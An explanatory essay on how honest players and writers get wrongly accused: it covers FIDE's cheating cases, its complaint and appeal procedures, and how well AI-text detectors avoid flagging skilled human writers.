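All three agreed that he had engaged in cyberbullying and failed to act as a role model. By two votes to one, the chamber also found him guilty of disrespecting other players' dignity, harassment, psychological abuse, unjustified accusations, reckless accusations of cheating, and failure to cooperate with the investigation. It acquitted him of dishonesty or irresponsibility damaging to the sport, of a similar charge about accountability, and of causing reputational harm.

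The chamber unanimously banned him for two years from playing in FIDE competitions or working as an arbiter, organiser, coach or trainer. It suspended the second year for a three-year probation period, so he will serve only one year if he commits no further breach. It also ordered him to do twelve months of unpaid service to the chess community.

The ruling did not declare Kramnik's statistics wrong. The Fair Play Commission had submitted an expert review by Regan, Smerdon and Sonas that also drew on Rosenthal's work. But the experts had only fragments of Kramnik's method, he had refused to answer the investigators' questions, and he disputed their account of what he measured. The chamber concluded that the review could not definitively prove his system unreliable until he had fully disclosed its components. FIDE stressed in its summary that the findings concerned how he had publicized his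 allegations and how they affected others.

The majority nevertheless held that he had no adequate basis for naming people. Nobody had scientifically validated his method, and qualified experts had criticised it. If he thought his results justified further inquiry, he could have reported them through FIDE's confidential procedure. The majority added that general worries about online cheating are not grounds for accusing particular people. The chamber also observed that Regan and the online platforms have their own detection methods but don't publish data on named players.

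Arfa, who chaired the chamber, dissented on five of the eight convictions, including both for making accusations. He argued that Kramnik had wanted to prompt investigations, not to harm anyone, and that merely publishing statistics is not an accusation. As a comparison, he cited the case over the Niemann game, in which FIDE had not treated Carlsen's wordless withdrawal as an accusation. Even if Kramnik had accused people, Arfa wrote, he had reasonable grounds. Fabiano Caruana had publicly criticised unchecked cheating in Titled Tuesday, and another elite player, Alireza Firouzja, had said Naroditsky "should be banned or something". The experts who reviewed Kramnik's model could not refute it, so Arfa thought it wrong to dismiss it as unverified.

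The majority has the stronger argument. Investigators can't refute a method they haven't seen, but an undisclosed method can't justify a public accusation either. If it could, accusers would be safest explaining nothing. Other players' suspicions add little support, because strong players are often wrong about who is cheating. In Smerdon's experiment, nearly a third of the accusations were against honest opponents. Arfa's claim that there was no reliable evidence of an accusation is also hard to reconcile with the unanimous finding of bullying, which he joined. That finding lists "Cheating Tuesdays" among Kramnik's "explicit allegations of cheating".

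Kramnik's side has some legitimate complaints about the process. The Management Board relied mostly on web links instead of copies of the posts, contrary to the commission's rules, and the chamber set aside evidence it considered unreliable. A majority accepted that he had repeatedly offered to cooperate with FIDE on detecting cheats and that nothing had come of it. It also noted that FIDE had shown no urgency about posts from 2023 and 2024, and suggested that distress over Naroditsky's death had prompted the complaint. The delay also hurt the players Kramnik named, because an earlier ruling might have stopped the posts or forced him to explain his method.

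About a week after the decision, Kramnik announced an appeal, alleging repeated procedural violations (Алешин, *Крамник обжаловал дисквалификацию ФИДЕ*, 2026). He then took his case to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) in Lausanne. In September he said he had also sued FIDE in a Lausanne district court for about $675,000 in damages (РИА Новости, *Стала известна дата слушаний в CAS по апелляции Крамника на решение FIDE*, 2026). CAS's *List of hearings* gave 4 December 2026 as the date for his case against FIDE. No outcome was public by 5 December.

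### When there was a phone

Igors Rausis first drew the kind of statistical suspicion that troubled Kramnik. Rausis, a grandmaster who had represented Latvia and Bangladesh before the Czech Republic, gained almost 200 rating points in his fifties and came close to 2700, an elite level that hardly anyone first reaches at that age. FIDE's Fair Play Commission followed his results for some time without publicly accusing him. At a tournament in Strasbourg in July 2019, someone photographed him using a phone in a toilet cubicle, and he admitted to cheating. FIDE later banned him for six years and revoked his title.

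His rating could have risen in the same way as an honest late developer's. The statistics gave officials a reason to watch him, and the phone was evidence of what he had done. If they had watched an honest player in the same way, they would have found nothing, and that player might never have known.

Officials at the Spanish team championship in October 2024 found a phone in a toilet and linked it to Kirill Shevchenko, a Ukrainian-born grandmaster who played for Romania. FIDE banned him for three years, with one year suspended. The active part of the ban ended on 18 October 2026, according to Chessdom. FIDE later revoked his grandmaster title. But *FIDE Strips Shevchenko Of GM Title, Upholds 3-Year Ban In Cheating Case* notes that he could still earn a living as a private or remote coach during the ban.

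When officials find a phone, they still have to show whose it is and whether the player used it for chess, since people also carry phones for innocent reasons. Witnesses, handwriting or the device itself can help answer these questions, so an innocent player has a realistic chance of rebutting the charge. Nakamura had no comparable way to rebut the claim that he had won too often.

On the day the Shevchenko story broke, Chessdom ran a headline in which Kramnik called the case "expected". Someone who publicly doubts many players will probably be right about a few, so one correct suspicion is weak evidence against the others he doubts. Kramnik may still have had good reasons to suspect Shevchenko in particular.

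## What protection do accused players have, and how do they appeal?

FIDE gives accused players access to the evidence against them, the right to a lawyer and two levels of appeal, and it can punish people who accuse others recklessly. But if a player's z-score passes the official threshold, FIDE presumes that she cheated unless she proves otherwise. Private platforms close far more accounts than FIDE bans players, and their own staff judge the appeals.

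### From a complaint form to Lausanne

Suppose an opponent wants to report the sixteen-year-old from the opening example, who is rated 2100 and has just scored six and a half out of nine against players rated 2300. Under the regulations FIDE has applied since November 2024, anyone with a FIDE number can complain, but they must do so in writing on an official form and list every reason. During the tournament, the form goes to the chief fair play officer, or to the chief arbiter if there isn't one. That official must warn the complainant about the penalty for a manifestly unfounded complaint, and may dismiss the complaint on the spot. Someone who complains after the tournament must explain the delay. FIDE's ethics chamber was still quoting this version of the regulations in July 2026, in *Alleged bullying by GM Vladimir Kramnik*.

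At an ordinary open tournament, the case normally goes to the national federation, which runs its own investigation. It must also go to FIDE's Fair Play Commission if either side holds a title of FIDE Master or above, as many players rated 2300 do. If the Commission takes the case, a panel of up to three people examines the physical, observational and statistical evidence. The panel can dismiss the complaint by itself only if it is unanimous. It then sends the accused player a brief note, which may be the first she hears of the case. If the panel does not dismiss the complaint, it must tell her about the case in writing and let her respond before the whole Commission decides, by majority vote, whether to send it to the Ethics and Disciplinary Commission.

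FIDE's ethics commission follows the *EDC Procedural Rules* (2022), under which an accused player can read the whole case file, present evidence and receive a reasoned decision. A parent, or someone the parent appoints, represents a minor. The player has at most three weeks to answer the charges unless the chamber grants an extension. That is very little time for a teenager's family to find a lawyer and a statistician, and evidence they miss is hard to add later. The appeal chamber accepts new evidence only if the player did not have it during the original case or could not readily see that it mattered.

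The Shevchenko case, which began when a phone was found in a toilet, shows how long the stages take. The dates come from FIDE's announcement of the first decision and from its appeal ruling, *Alleged cheating at the Spanish Team Championship* (2025), reprinted in Chessdom's *Three-year worldwide ban for Kirill Shevchenko, Grandmaster title is revoked* (2025).

| Stage | Who decides | Deadlines and fees | Shevchenko |
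|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation | Panel of up to three, then a vote of the Fair Play Commission | "A reasonable time" | Phone found 13 October 2024, report sent on by 26 December |
| First instance | Three members of the ethics commission | Three weeks to answer; target of two to three months for a decision | Decision 15 March 2025, sent to the parties 26 March |
| Internal appeal | Different members of the ethics commission | 21 days to appeal; €500; same target | Appeals filed 14 and 15 April, outcome reported 29 August |
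| Court of Arbitration for Sport | Arbitrators outside FIDE | 21 days to appeal | – |

The 2022 rules set the appeal fee at €150, but FIDE's decisions from 2025 and 2026 list €500. FIDE can waive the fee for a player in financial hardship and refunds it if the appeal had merit. The Fair Play Commission pays no fee when it appeals. Nobody can extend the deadline for the last stage, according to CAS's *code procedural rules*.

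Lawyers cost far more than the fees. Shevchenko asked FIDE to contribute 10,500 Swiss francs to his legal costs, but under the rules neither side recovers such costs, so even an honest player who wins at every stage has to pay for her defence.

An appeal can also backfire. The first chamber banned Shevchenko but let him keep his grandmaster title. He appealed to shorten the ban, the Fair Play Commission appealed to remove the title, and the Commission won.

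The greatest danger to an innocent player may come before any hearing. FIDE provisionally suspended Shevchenko on 18 October, a day after the Commission asked for it and three days before he confessed. Players cannot appeal a provisional suspension. FIDE counted Shevchenko's towards his ban, so it didn't lengthen his time out of chess, but an innocent player would have lost five months of chess before the first decision.

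### Penalties for careless accusers

Under the rule that most directly protects exceptional players, a complaint is manifestly unfounded if it rests solely on the "unsupported assumption" that someone is playing better than her rating. For example, an opponent's complaint would fail if its only basis were that no 2100 player could score six and a half points.

FIDE (2024) lists the word "unsupported" among the changes to the previous regulations but gives no reason for adding it. The addition makes some sense, since a complaint backed by careful statistical screening has a stronger basis than one prompted only by a surprising result. But the regulations don't define support. A complainant might think that 228 engine matches in 400 moves is enough, although that number means little without the right baseline.

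The rule also restricts only complainants. The Commission may open an investigation based on any information it receives, so even a hopeless complaint can lead officials to test the player's games. That is probably unavoidable, and a quiet test does an honest player little harm if officials estimate her strength realistically.

Accusing someone of cheating, publicly or privately, without acceptable grounds for a reasonable suspicion is itself an offence. As an exception, players may tell an arbiter in confidence during a competition that they would like someone watched, and FIDE's tribunals expect worried players to do so. In FIDE's *Decision on the Magnus Carlsen / Hans Niemann case*, the chamber held that Carlsen should have made a confidential complaint instead of withdrawing. The majority that convicted Kramnik took a similar view.

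The test for an unfounded accusation favors accusers. An accusation counts as founded if a reasonable person, given the evidence, would believe that cheating *could* have occurred. Many reasonable people might believe that about any teenager who beats a string of masters, and the rule about ratings would then have little effect. The Carlsen case suggests a stricter reading. According to *Carlsen Not Guilty On 3/4 Counts In Niemann Ruling*, the chamber asked what a neutral person would think after Niemann had publicly confessed to cheating online. An honest junior's good result is not equivalent to such a confession.

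Someone who files a manifestly unfounded complaint can receive a warning, and the Commission may refer severe or repeated cases to the ethics commission. An accusation is severe if it damages or distracts the accused player, usually because the accuser has spread it to other players or on social media.

Until 2024 the regulations also contained a comment on the accused player's right to reputation and her right to play "without undue psychological distress". A genuine suspicion could limit those rights, but they prevailed if the allegation was unfounded. FIDE deleted the comment, and its list of changes gives only "on request" as the reason. Reckless accusation is still an offence, but the deleted comment addressed the harm an honest player can suffer long before a verdict.

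FIDE keeps complaints and investigations confidential until the Commission finishes its work, and it can discipline anyone who leaks them. Confidentiality protects players best when the suspicion is purely statistical and nobody has confronted them, but it cannot protect a player whom arbiters expel mid-tournament. For example, Chessdom's first headline about Shevchenko appeared the day after arbiters found the phone.

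### When the player has to prove her innocence

Anyone who relies on a fact before FIDE's ethics commission ordinarily has to prove it. The standard of proof is the "comfortable satisfaction" of the judges, which FIDE takes from the Court of Arbitration for Sport. It lies between the balance of probabilities, which is enough in most civil lawsuits, and proof beyond reasonable doubt, which criminal courts require. For chess, FIDE's regulations equate this standard with 99 to 99.9 percent confidence.

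If an approved statistical test puts a player above the threshold of 5.00 in person or 4.25 online, the burden of proof moves to her. The argument for this rule is strongest online, where a player at home can run an engine unseen and her moves may be the only evidence. If FIDE always required a phone or a witness, it could hardly ever act against a reasonably careful online cheat. A correctly rated honest player will also almost never pass the threshold, and one who does may still rebut the presumption that she cheated.

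The weak point is whether the player is "correctly rated". Among players whose ratings are 200 points too low, as in the earlier example, the chance that a flagged player cheated is about 97 percent online after 270 moves, and only 75 to 86 percent in person. If a chamber assumed such a player's rating was correct and applied the presumption, it could convict her on evidence that doesn't meet FIDE's standard.

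Tornelo's *International sports law and chess* disputes a FIDE official's claim that sports law has no presumption of innocence. Some offences do not depend on intent, such as speeding, where a driver is guilty even if the speedometer was broken. The presumption of innocence applies when an offence requires intent, and FIDE defines cheating with a device as its *deliberate* use. The evidence also differs from that in doping cases. A drug test finds the forbidden substance in the athlete's body, whereas a z-score shows only that honest play of that quality would be rare.

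The presumption is also lopsided, because a high score counts as proof of guilt but a normal score doesn't count as proof of innocence. Shevchenko's lawyers pointed out that Regan's tests had produced no statistical evidence against him. The Fair Play Commission replied that one of his games scored above 2.50 on three of eight tests. It conceded that it could not fairly single out that game, but insisted that the results did not exonerate him. That was reasonable in his case, because he had admitted to using a chess app on the phone. In general, though, a normal score should count as some evidence of innocence. If a test catches half of all cheats, passing it roughly halves the odds of guilt.

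In its regulations, FIDE calls cases based only on statistics "assumed cheating" and handles them on the same fast track as lesser violations, such as bringing a phone into the playing hall. Under FIDE's *Procedural Rules of the Fair Play Commission*, the Commission can impose only a ban of one, two or three months on this track. The player may admit guilt and accept the ban, or ask a single member of the ethics commission to decide the case on its merits.

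The short ban limits the damage if the Commission is wrong. But it also gives an innocent player a reason to confess, since she could be playing again within three months instead of paying a lawyer to dispute the statistics. If she contests the charge, only one person hears her case, even though statistical evidence is the hardest kind to understand, while a player caught with a phone gets a chamber of three. It would make more sense to give the larger panel, with an independent statistician, to players whom FIDE accuses on statistics alone.

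### What an honest player could offer

An accused player cannot prove directly that she had no help on any of 400 moves, so her best defence is usually to dispute the baseline. Suppose she matched the engine on 250 of those moves. On the coin-flip model, that gives a z-score of 5.0 if her strength is 2100. If she can show that she was playing at 2400, the same moves give a z-score of 3.1. That is below the threshold, so the presumption no longer applies and FIDE has to prove its case.

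To show this, she could use results from other supervised events, training records, or her coach's testimony about her improvement. Good results after the disputed tournament would help too, but a provisional suspension would stop her from getting them in official competition.

A Dutch teenager tried a version of this defence after arbiters found a phone in his sock and he refused to unlock it. His z-score was also above the 2.50 that FIDE accepts as supporting evidence. *FIDE Bans Dutch Teenager After Phone Found Hidden In Sock* reports that he argued his rating rested on only a few games, which made his strong results misleading. The chamber convicted him, and FIDE's *List of Decisions* records a three-year ban with one year suspended. A somewhat unreliable rating was unlikely to outweigh a hidden phone, but the argument is sound, and a chamber should take it much more seriously when the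 z-score is the only evidence.

Other evidence might explain some of an accused player's moves. If she prepared an opening at home to move 20, a dated computer file could show that she knew those moves before the game, and her expert could ask Regan to leave them out of his analysis. The expert could also check whether her positions were unusually forcing. But no other test is approved, so the expert cannot respond with a z-score from one. The ethics commission can give other analyses whatever weight it likes.

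In-person players can also point to searches, scans and arbiters who watched them. The burden of these checks falls partly on winners. *Malcolm Pein on Unfair Play* (Pein, 2025) includes a letter to FIDE from Nigel Povah, who manages the English senior teams. Povah had heard second-hand that officials effectively strip-searched a woman at the 2025 world senior team championships after she won her first four games. A player also told Povah that he and his opponent spent about 30 minutes being searched after a 15-move draw. A quick scan before every game would give honest players useful evidence without singling out those who are doing well.

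Online players have less evidence to offer in their defence, unless the organiser recorded their screen and room. Even a z-score below the threshold may not protect them, because FIDE can find a "suspected fair play violation" from video, expert opinion and other circumstances when the statistics are insufficient. In 2024 it began accepting opinions from international masters and other specialists as well as grandmasters. Experienced players did poorly in Smerdon and von Hippel's experiment, which is a reason for caution in relying on such opinions.

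In 2021, before the current regulations, a fair play panel disqualified 20 players from the women's rapid tournament of an online event while acknowledging that it had no proof of actual cheating, as Doggers reports in *FIDE World University Championship Participants Disqualified Without 'Proof Of Actual Cheating'*. One of them, Iulija Osmak, lost a world title she had held for almost three days. A separate investigation disputed the decision.

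The presumption would be easier to defend if it applied only when the z-score passed the threshold even at the top of the player's plausible range of strength, and if the Fair Play Commission had to prove that range. This change would greatly help improving juniors but do little for most real cheats in purely statistical cases, because play that far exceeds their rating usually also exceeds a rating 200 points higher.

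### Closed accounts

Most people accused of using an engine never go through FIDE's procedure, because they play on private sites. Chess.com closes a member's account if its fair-play team concludes that the member cheated. The member can appeal to the company, which has often let people who admit cheating open a new account. Lichess usually marks the account publicly as having broken its terms and stops it from playing ordinary opponents. Its moderators consider appeals. Lichess publishes much of its software, including detection tools, while Chess.com keeps its methods secret. On both sites, the organisation that made the accusation also hears the appeal, and FIDE's rules provide no further appeal.

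FIDE has used a similar arrangement on its own playing site, FIDE Online Arena. According to FIDE's policy for the site, one team monitors the games with an outside company's software and also decides on the punishment. The team includes chess masters and legal experts, which should help, but nobody on it is independent of the original suspicion.

An outside check can change the result considerably. Chess.com had alleged that Niemann cheated in more than 100 online games. When FIDE investigated, Regan found cheating in about 32 to 55, according to the Californian broadcaster KEYT. Regan's test may have missed some games, so the difference doesn't prove that Chess.com was wrong about the rest. But Niemann got a second opinion only because his case had become a worldwide scandal, and an ordinary member whose account is closed has to rely on Chess.com's own finding.

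Chess.com's closure figures can't show how often it makes mistakes. At the January 2026 rate of 0.52 percent, it closes 5,200 accounts for every million active users. If 99 percent of those closures were correct, the low end of what FIDE calls comfortable satisfaction, 52 honest people would still lose their accounts. The number of closures it later reversed would be useful, but only as a minimum count of its mistakes. Many honest people will give up without appealing, and others will lose their appeals because they don't know which games to explain.

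Platforms have a good reason to keep their exact tests secret, because a cheat who knew them could ask an engine for just enough help to pass. Keeping a case private also protects the accused, especially if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. FIDE publishes its decisions, and its *List of Decisions* names a player banned for two years in 2026 who appears to be a minor. *EDC Case no. 2 2026* (2026) records that the ethics commission sent its notice to the player's mother. FIDE's rules allow it to publish such a decision without the name, and it should do so when the player is a child.

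Withholding evidence from an accused player, unlike withholding it from the public, can prevent her from defending herself. She cannot produce her opening notes without knowing which games look suspicious, or explain that the rating the site assumed is out of date without knowing what it was. FIDE's ethics rules contain a reasonable compromise for sensitive evidence. The commission may examine it without the parties present, but to use it against someone, it must tell her what kind of evidence it is and let her respond. A platform could similarly give the accused player the list of games, the strength it assumed and the size of the discrepancy, while showing the algorithm only to an outside reviewer bound to secrecy.

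## Do AI-text detectors flag good writers?

The best current detectors rarely flag good writers who work without AI. In tests from 2026, two leading commercial detectors flagged none of 495 passages by well-known authors. Many older and free detectors do much worse, but their best-documented errors were in flagging people writing in a second language, not the most skilled writers. There is little evidence on the effect of skill itself, because researchers usually group writers by native language and almost never by how well they write.

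### Two ways to score a text

Many detectors start from perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. The model goes through the text word by word and gives a probability to each word that actually comes next. Over N words,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(word, given the words before it) ).

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. If the model gives every word a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. Language models mostly write words to which they assign a high probability, so low perplexity counts as a sign of AI. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the commercial detector GPTZero combines perplexity with "burstiness", which is how much predictability varies across a text.

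Several kinds of good prose also have low perplexity. Careful editors remove odd word choices, and lawyers and scholars reuse set phrases. Much-quoted prose, such as the Declaration of Independence, may have the lowest perplexity of all, because it appears so often in training data that a model can reproduce it almost word for word. Fresh imagery and rare words raise perplexity, so detectors that treat low perplexity as a sign of AI are more likely to flag a clear writer than an inventive one.

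Raw perplexity has the same flaw as counting a chess player's engine matches without accounting for forced moves. Some newer methods add a baseline. Binoculars, an open-source detector, compares a text's perplexity with a measure of how low a probability a second model assigns to one language model's predictions for the same passage. A recipe or legal clause that anyone could complete then no longer looks suspicious merely for being predictable.

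The other main design is a trained classifier, a neural network that learns from labelled examples to distinguish human text from AI text. *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* (Emi, 2025) describes how Emi's company, Pangram Labs, trains one. The company searches huge collections of human documents for ones that read like AI, has an AI write a similar-sounding "mirror" of each, and trains the network on the pairs. Training penalizes false positives far more heavily than missed AI texts.

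A classifier can still learn the wrong difference between human and AI text. An early Pangram model did very well on Wikipedia articles from its own dataset but badly on articles that staff had collected by hand. It had learned to recognise a quirk in how the dataset's human articles formatted pronunciations. In the same way, if the human examples in the training data are mostly rough student essays and the AI examples are polished, a classifier may learn to treat polished prose as a sign of AI.

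Pangram also refuses to release a model that flags the Declaration of Independence or certain famous lines of literature. This check prevents embarrassing failures, but it gives talented students little assurance that the detector won't flag their new writing.

### Prose has no best move

Chess players match the engine's moves more often as they improve, because both are searching for the same best move, and this brings champions closer to a cheating detector's cutoff. Writers have no such reason to sound more like a chatbot as they improve, and may well sound less like one, so better writers don't necessarily come closer to a text detector's cutoff.

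Writers lack the protection that chess players get from ratings, because grades depend on the marker and the task. An essay question has many good answers, so nobody can work out how often an honest writer of a given skill should choose a particular word. Most text detectors therefore use one fixed cutoff for all writers.

Some habits that readers associate with AI are also habits of good essayists. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked leading AI models to name the source of a text and explain their answers. The models associated Anthropic's Claude with dry wit, quiet endings and charity towards opposing views, and OpenAI's GPT models with aphorisms, balanced contrasts and carefully hedged claims. Writing teachers recommend several of these habits, so a reader who treats any one of them as proof of AI use will accuse some good writers.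 A detector can avoid this by weighing many features together.

The same research suggests one advantage for established authors. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the author of 92 percent of stories by writers it rated as very familiar, but of none of the 91 stories by writers unfamiliar to it. If a detector built on such a model recognises a famous novelist's style, it may be less likely to mistake her work for AI than a newcomer's. Desai and colleagues did not test whether recognising the author affects the human-or-AI verdict.

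### The writers early detectors wronged

The best-known evidence of unfair errors comes from Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. They ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on average the detectors flagged 61 percent as AI-generated. All seven flagged the same 18 essays, and 89 were flagged by at least one. The same detectors made almost no mistakes on 88 essays by American eighth-graders.

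The 18 essays that every detector flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the rest, which suggests that limited vocabulary triggered the flags. Liang and colleagues then had ChatGPT enrich the word choices in the TOEFL essays. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) recounts that the average flag rate fell to 11.6 percent, even though the essays now contained AI wording. Simplifying the vocabulary of the eighth-graders' essays raised their flag rate. These detectors were therefore more likely to flag students who wrote in plain English than those with a richer vocabulary.

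Later work found that this bias is avoidable. In a 2024 study, Jiang, a research scientist at ETS, and her colleagues built detectors for essays from the GRE, the graduate admissions test that ETS runs. The detectors used linguistic features and perplexity. They were close to 100 percent accurate, with no evidence of bias against non-native speakers. The researchers had a large advantage over a commercial company because they knew the task and could train on honest answers to it. A company whose detector has to judge novels, lab reports and cover letters cannot fit it so closely to each.

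*Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Pangram's developers, reports no false positives on the 91 TOEFL essays. But those essays have been public for years, and Masrour and colleagues warn that developers can easily train on published benchmarks.

The choice of detector still matters a lot, as the dataset of Park and colleagues shows. It contains manuscripts by non-native scholars from 2018 to 2022. Almost all of them predate ChatGPT, so any flag is very probably an error. The table gives the false-positive rates of five of the 13 detectors in the study, before and after professional human editing.

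| Detector | What it measures | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | Raw predictability | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Predictability compared with other possible wordings | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| Binoculars | Predictability compared across two models | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| RoBERTa | Early trained classifier | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| MAGE | Trained classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |

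A test that flags nearly everything provides almost no information, and the default cutoffs of the raw-predictability methods clearly don't suit academic prose. But neither design is inherently safe or dangerous, and polish can raise or lower the error rate.

### Tests on professional prose

Commercial detectors do much better than most free ones. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial products and one open-source classifier on genres that included novels, news, blogs and reviews. According to The Decoder, Pangram's error rates were almost zero on medium and long passages, and GPTZero and Originality.ai wrongly flagged at most 1 percent of longer human texts. The open-source classifier flagged up to 78 percent of human texts, according to a research brief from BFI, the University of Chicago institute that published the study. All three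 commercial products were less accurate on passages under 50 words, according to Chicago Booth.

Epoch AI ran the most direct test of skilled writers, using 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all published before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none. Originality.ai flagged 19, including 16 of the 165 fiction passages, a false-positive rate of about 10 percent for fiction. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, a 2026 comparison of seven detectors, also found that Originality.ai is biased towards labelling human text as AI. GPTZero's use of perplexity should have made it more vulnerable to polished prose than Originality.ai, which is a trained classifier, but GPTZero did better in Epoch AI's test.

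Three other studies cover honest texts that are at least competent. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested abstracts of papers published between 2013 and 2015. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examined applications to a competitive American master's programme, including three years' worth from before ChatGPT could have had much influence. Desai and colleagues combined English texts from many public datasets.

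| Honest writing | Length | Pangram | GPTZero | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 495 passages by well-known authors (Epoch AI) | About 500 words | 0 flagged | 0 flagged | Originality.ai: 19 flagged |
| 306 published abstracts (Karr and colleagues) | 25 to 500 words | 0 flagged | 0 flagged | – |
| Master's applicants, 2020 to 2022 (Isley and colleagues) | At least five essays of 250 to 500 words | 0.3% of applicants | 0.8% of applicants | – |
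| 9,687 documents from public datasets (Desai and colleagues) | About 750 words on average | 0 flagged | – | Gemini 4 Carbon: 1 flagged |

The rates for applicants include anyone with at least one flagged essay, so the rates per essay are lower. Counting a "mixed" verdict as a flag raises the rates considerably. Isley and colleagues found no higher false-positive rate among international applicants.

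A detector that makes no errors in a sample may still make errors on other text. If its true error rate were 0.6 percent, it would have about a 5 percent chance of classifying 495 independent passages without a mistake. Epoch AI used five passages per author, and if a detector tends to get an author's passages all right or all wrong, the effective sample size is closer to 99 and the corresponding error rate is 3 percent. The 9,687 documents allow a much tighter limit of 0.03 percent, but they cover writers of every level.

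Famous passages may also be unusually easy for detectors to recognize as human. They have been online for years, and a detector's developers could have used some of them as examples of human writing. Dates could also help detectors, since a text that mentions 2015 was probably not written by a chatbot. Desai and colleagues tested this by changing every year in 190 documents to 2026. For three leading AI models, at most four of the 190 verdicts on prose changed, no more than when the researchers reran the test.

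### What is known about skill

None of these studies reports false-positive rates by essay score or grade, so the only evidence is indirect. Karr and colleagues found that texts with more academic vocabulary and more long words tended to get higher AI scores, with correlations of about 0.3. But they pooled human originals with AI rewrites, so the pattern may only mean that AI uses such words more often. Among Isley and colleagues' applicants, the share with flagged essays was about the same at every level of verbal test score. Most of those flags were probably correct, so this is better evidence of who uses AI than of who is wrongly flagged. Still, the result makes it less likely that detectors mainly flag the most verbally able writers.

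Isley and colleagues could take this further because they have quality scores for the essays written before ChatGPT. GPTZero probably flagged essays from only about 30 of those applicants, which is too few for a precise answer but enough to show whether nearly all of them were among the best writers.

Even without such a study, a low overall false-positive rate limits how often a detector can wrongly flag the best writers. If every false positive fell on the best 1 percent of writers, their false-positive rate would be 100 times the overall rate. Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues (2026) report in *Pangram 4 Technical Report* that their company's newest detector has an overall rate of 0.0041 percent, so at worst it would flag 0.41 percent of the best writers' texts, or 1 in 244. Emi quotes a rate of 0.51 percent from a Turnitin white paper, which would make the worst case 51 percent. This argument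 assumes that the company's test texts include excellent writers' work in proportion to their numbers.

The difference matters when someone is accused. Suppose 5 percent of essays are AI-written and Pangram 4 catches nearly all of them. The odds that a flagged essay is AI-written are then about 1,300 to 1 at the overall false-positive rate, but about 13 to 1 for a writer in the unlucky 1 percent.

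Genre can produce gaps this large. Masrour and colleagues' own false positive rates for Pangram 3.3 are 0.01 percent for long creative writing and 0.49 percent for poetry, about 50 times as high. Emi attributes weaker performance on poems and recipes to their short length and lack of complete sentences, and recommends against screening mathematics, lists and very formulaic writing. A gifted poet or mathematician may therefore be at more risk of being flagged than an equally gifted essayist because of the genre they write in.

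### The theoretical limit

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan et al., 2023) proves that the difference between two sources of text limits how well any detector can tell them apart. The paper measures this difference by total variation distance (TV), the most that the two sources' probabilities of producing a text in any given set can differ. TV is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text.

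Whatever cutoff a detector uses, its power can exceed its false-positive rate by at most TV. If TV is 0.5 and honest writers must almost never face a flag, the detector can catch only about half of AI texts. Averaging over all possible false-positive rates gives the bound

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher AI score than a randomly chosen human text. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. If the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of AI and human text is 0.1, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.595. Sadasivan and colleagues argued that TV would shrink as language models learned to write more like people, leaving even the best detector little better than chance.

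Chakraborty and colleagues replied the same year, in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, that small differences add up. Unless the two sources are identical, TV approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of independent samples grows. Suppose AI uses some stylistic habit in 50 percent of sentences and a typical person uses it in 40 percent. TV is only 0.1 for one sentence, but about 0.69 for 100 sentences and about 0.98 for 500. Sentences in a real essay depend on one another, so the evidence accumulates more slowly, but several essays by the same person can be combined.

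So far, the evidence favours the reply. Glickenhaus and colleagues report that Pangram 4 misses 0.34 percent of AI texts and flags 0.0041 percent of human ones, which is possible only if the total variation distance (TV) is above 0.99 on their test texts. Models may have become better writers without writing more like humans, at least when they aren't asked to. When Epoch AI had three models imitate a specific author from five sample passages, Pangram missed 10 percent of the imitations overall and 25 percent of the scientific ones.

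But the reply is less reassuring for an honest writer with unusual habits, because it compares AI with people in general. A detector that flags anyone who uses the habit in more than 45 percent of sentences would flag an honest writer who uses it in 48 percent.

| Chance of a flag | 100 sentences | 500 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| AI text (50%) | 84% | 99% |
| Typical honest writer (40%) | 15% | 1% |
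| Unusual honest writer (48%) | 73% | 91% |

Longer samples make a detector less likely to flag typical writers but more certain to flag an unusual one. Similarly, when an honest chess player's rating is outdated, more games make the player look guiltier. Real detectors use many features, so few people will be on the wrong side of the cutoff overall, but running the same detector on more of their essays will not help those few.

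### People as detectors

Some people are very good at recognising AI prose. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) tested five people who often used AI and had experience in editing, writing or teaching. The five judged 300 non-fiction articles, half human and half AI, and explained each verdict. Their majority vote was wrong on only one article, even though some of the AI articles had been through a "humanizer", a rewriting step that disguises AI style. eSchool News (2025) reports that only one of the five automated detectors compared, Pangram, beat every individual expert.

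Ordinary professional judgment is much weaker. Isley and colleagues gave five admissions officers up to 100 essays each, half of which GPTZero had classified as AI. The officers' AUROC against GPTZero's labels was 0.70. GPTZero had classified as human almost a third of the essays they considered more likely AI than human, close to the share of wrong accusations in Smerdon's chess experiment. One officer gave nearly every essay the same score.

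However, the essays that officers called "very likely AI" received lower quality scores from the researchers' automated rating, so the officers were not simply suspecting the best essays. There were only 22 such judgments. Officers also tended to give lower marks to essays they thought were AI-written, even after the researchers adjusted for quality. An honest applicant whose writing sounds like a chatbot's may therefore lose marks without being accused of anything, which leaves her no decision to appeal.

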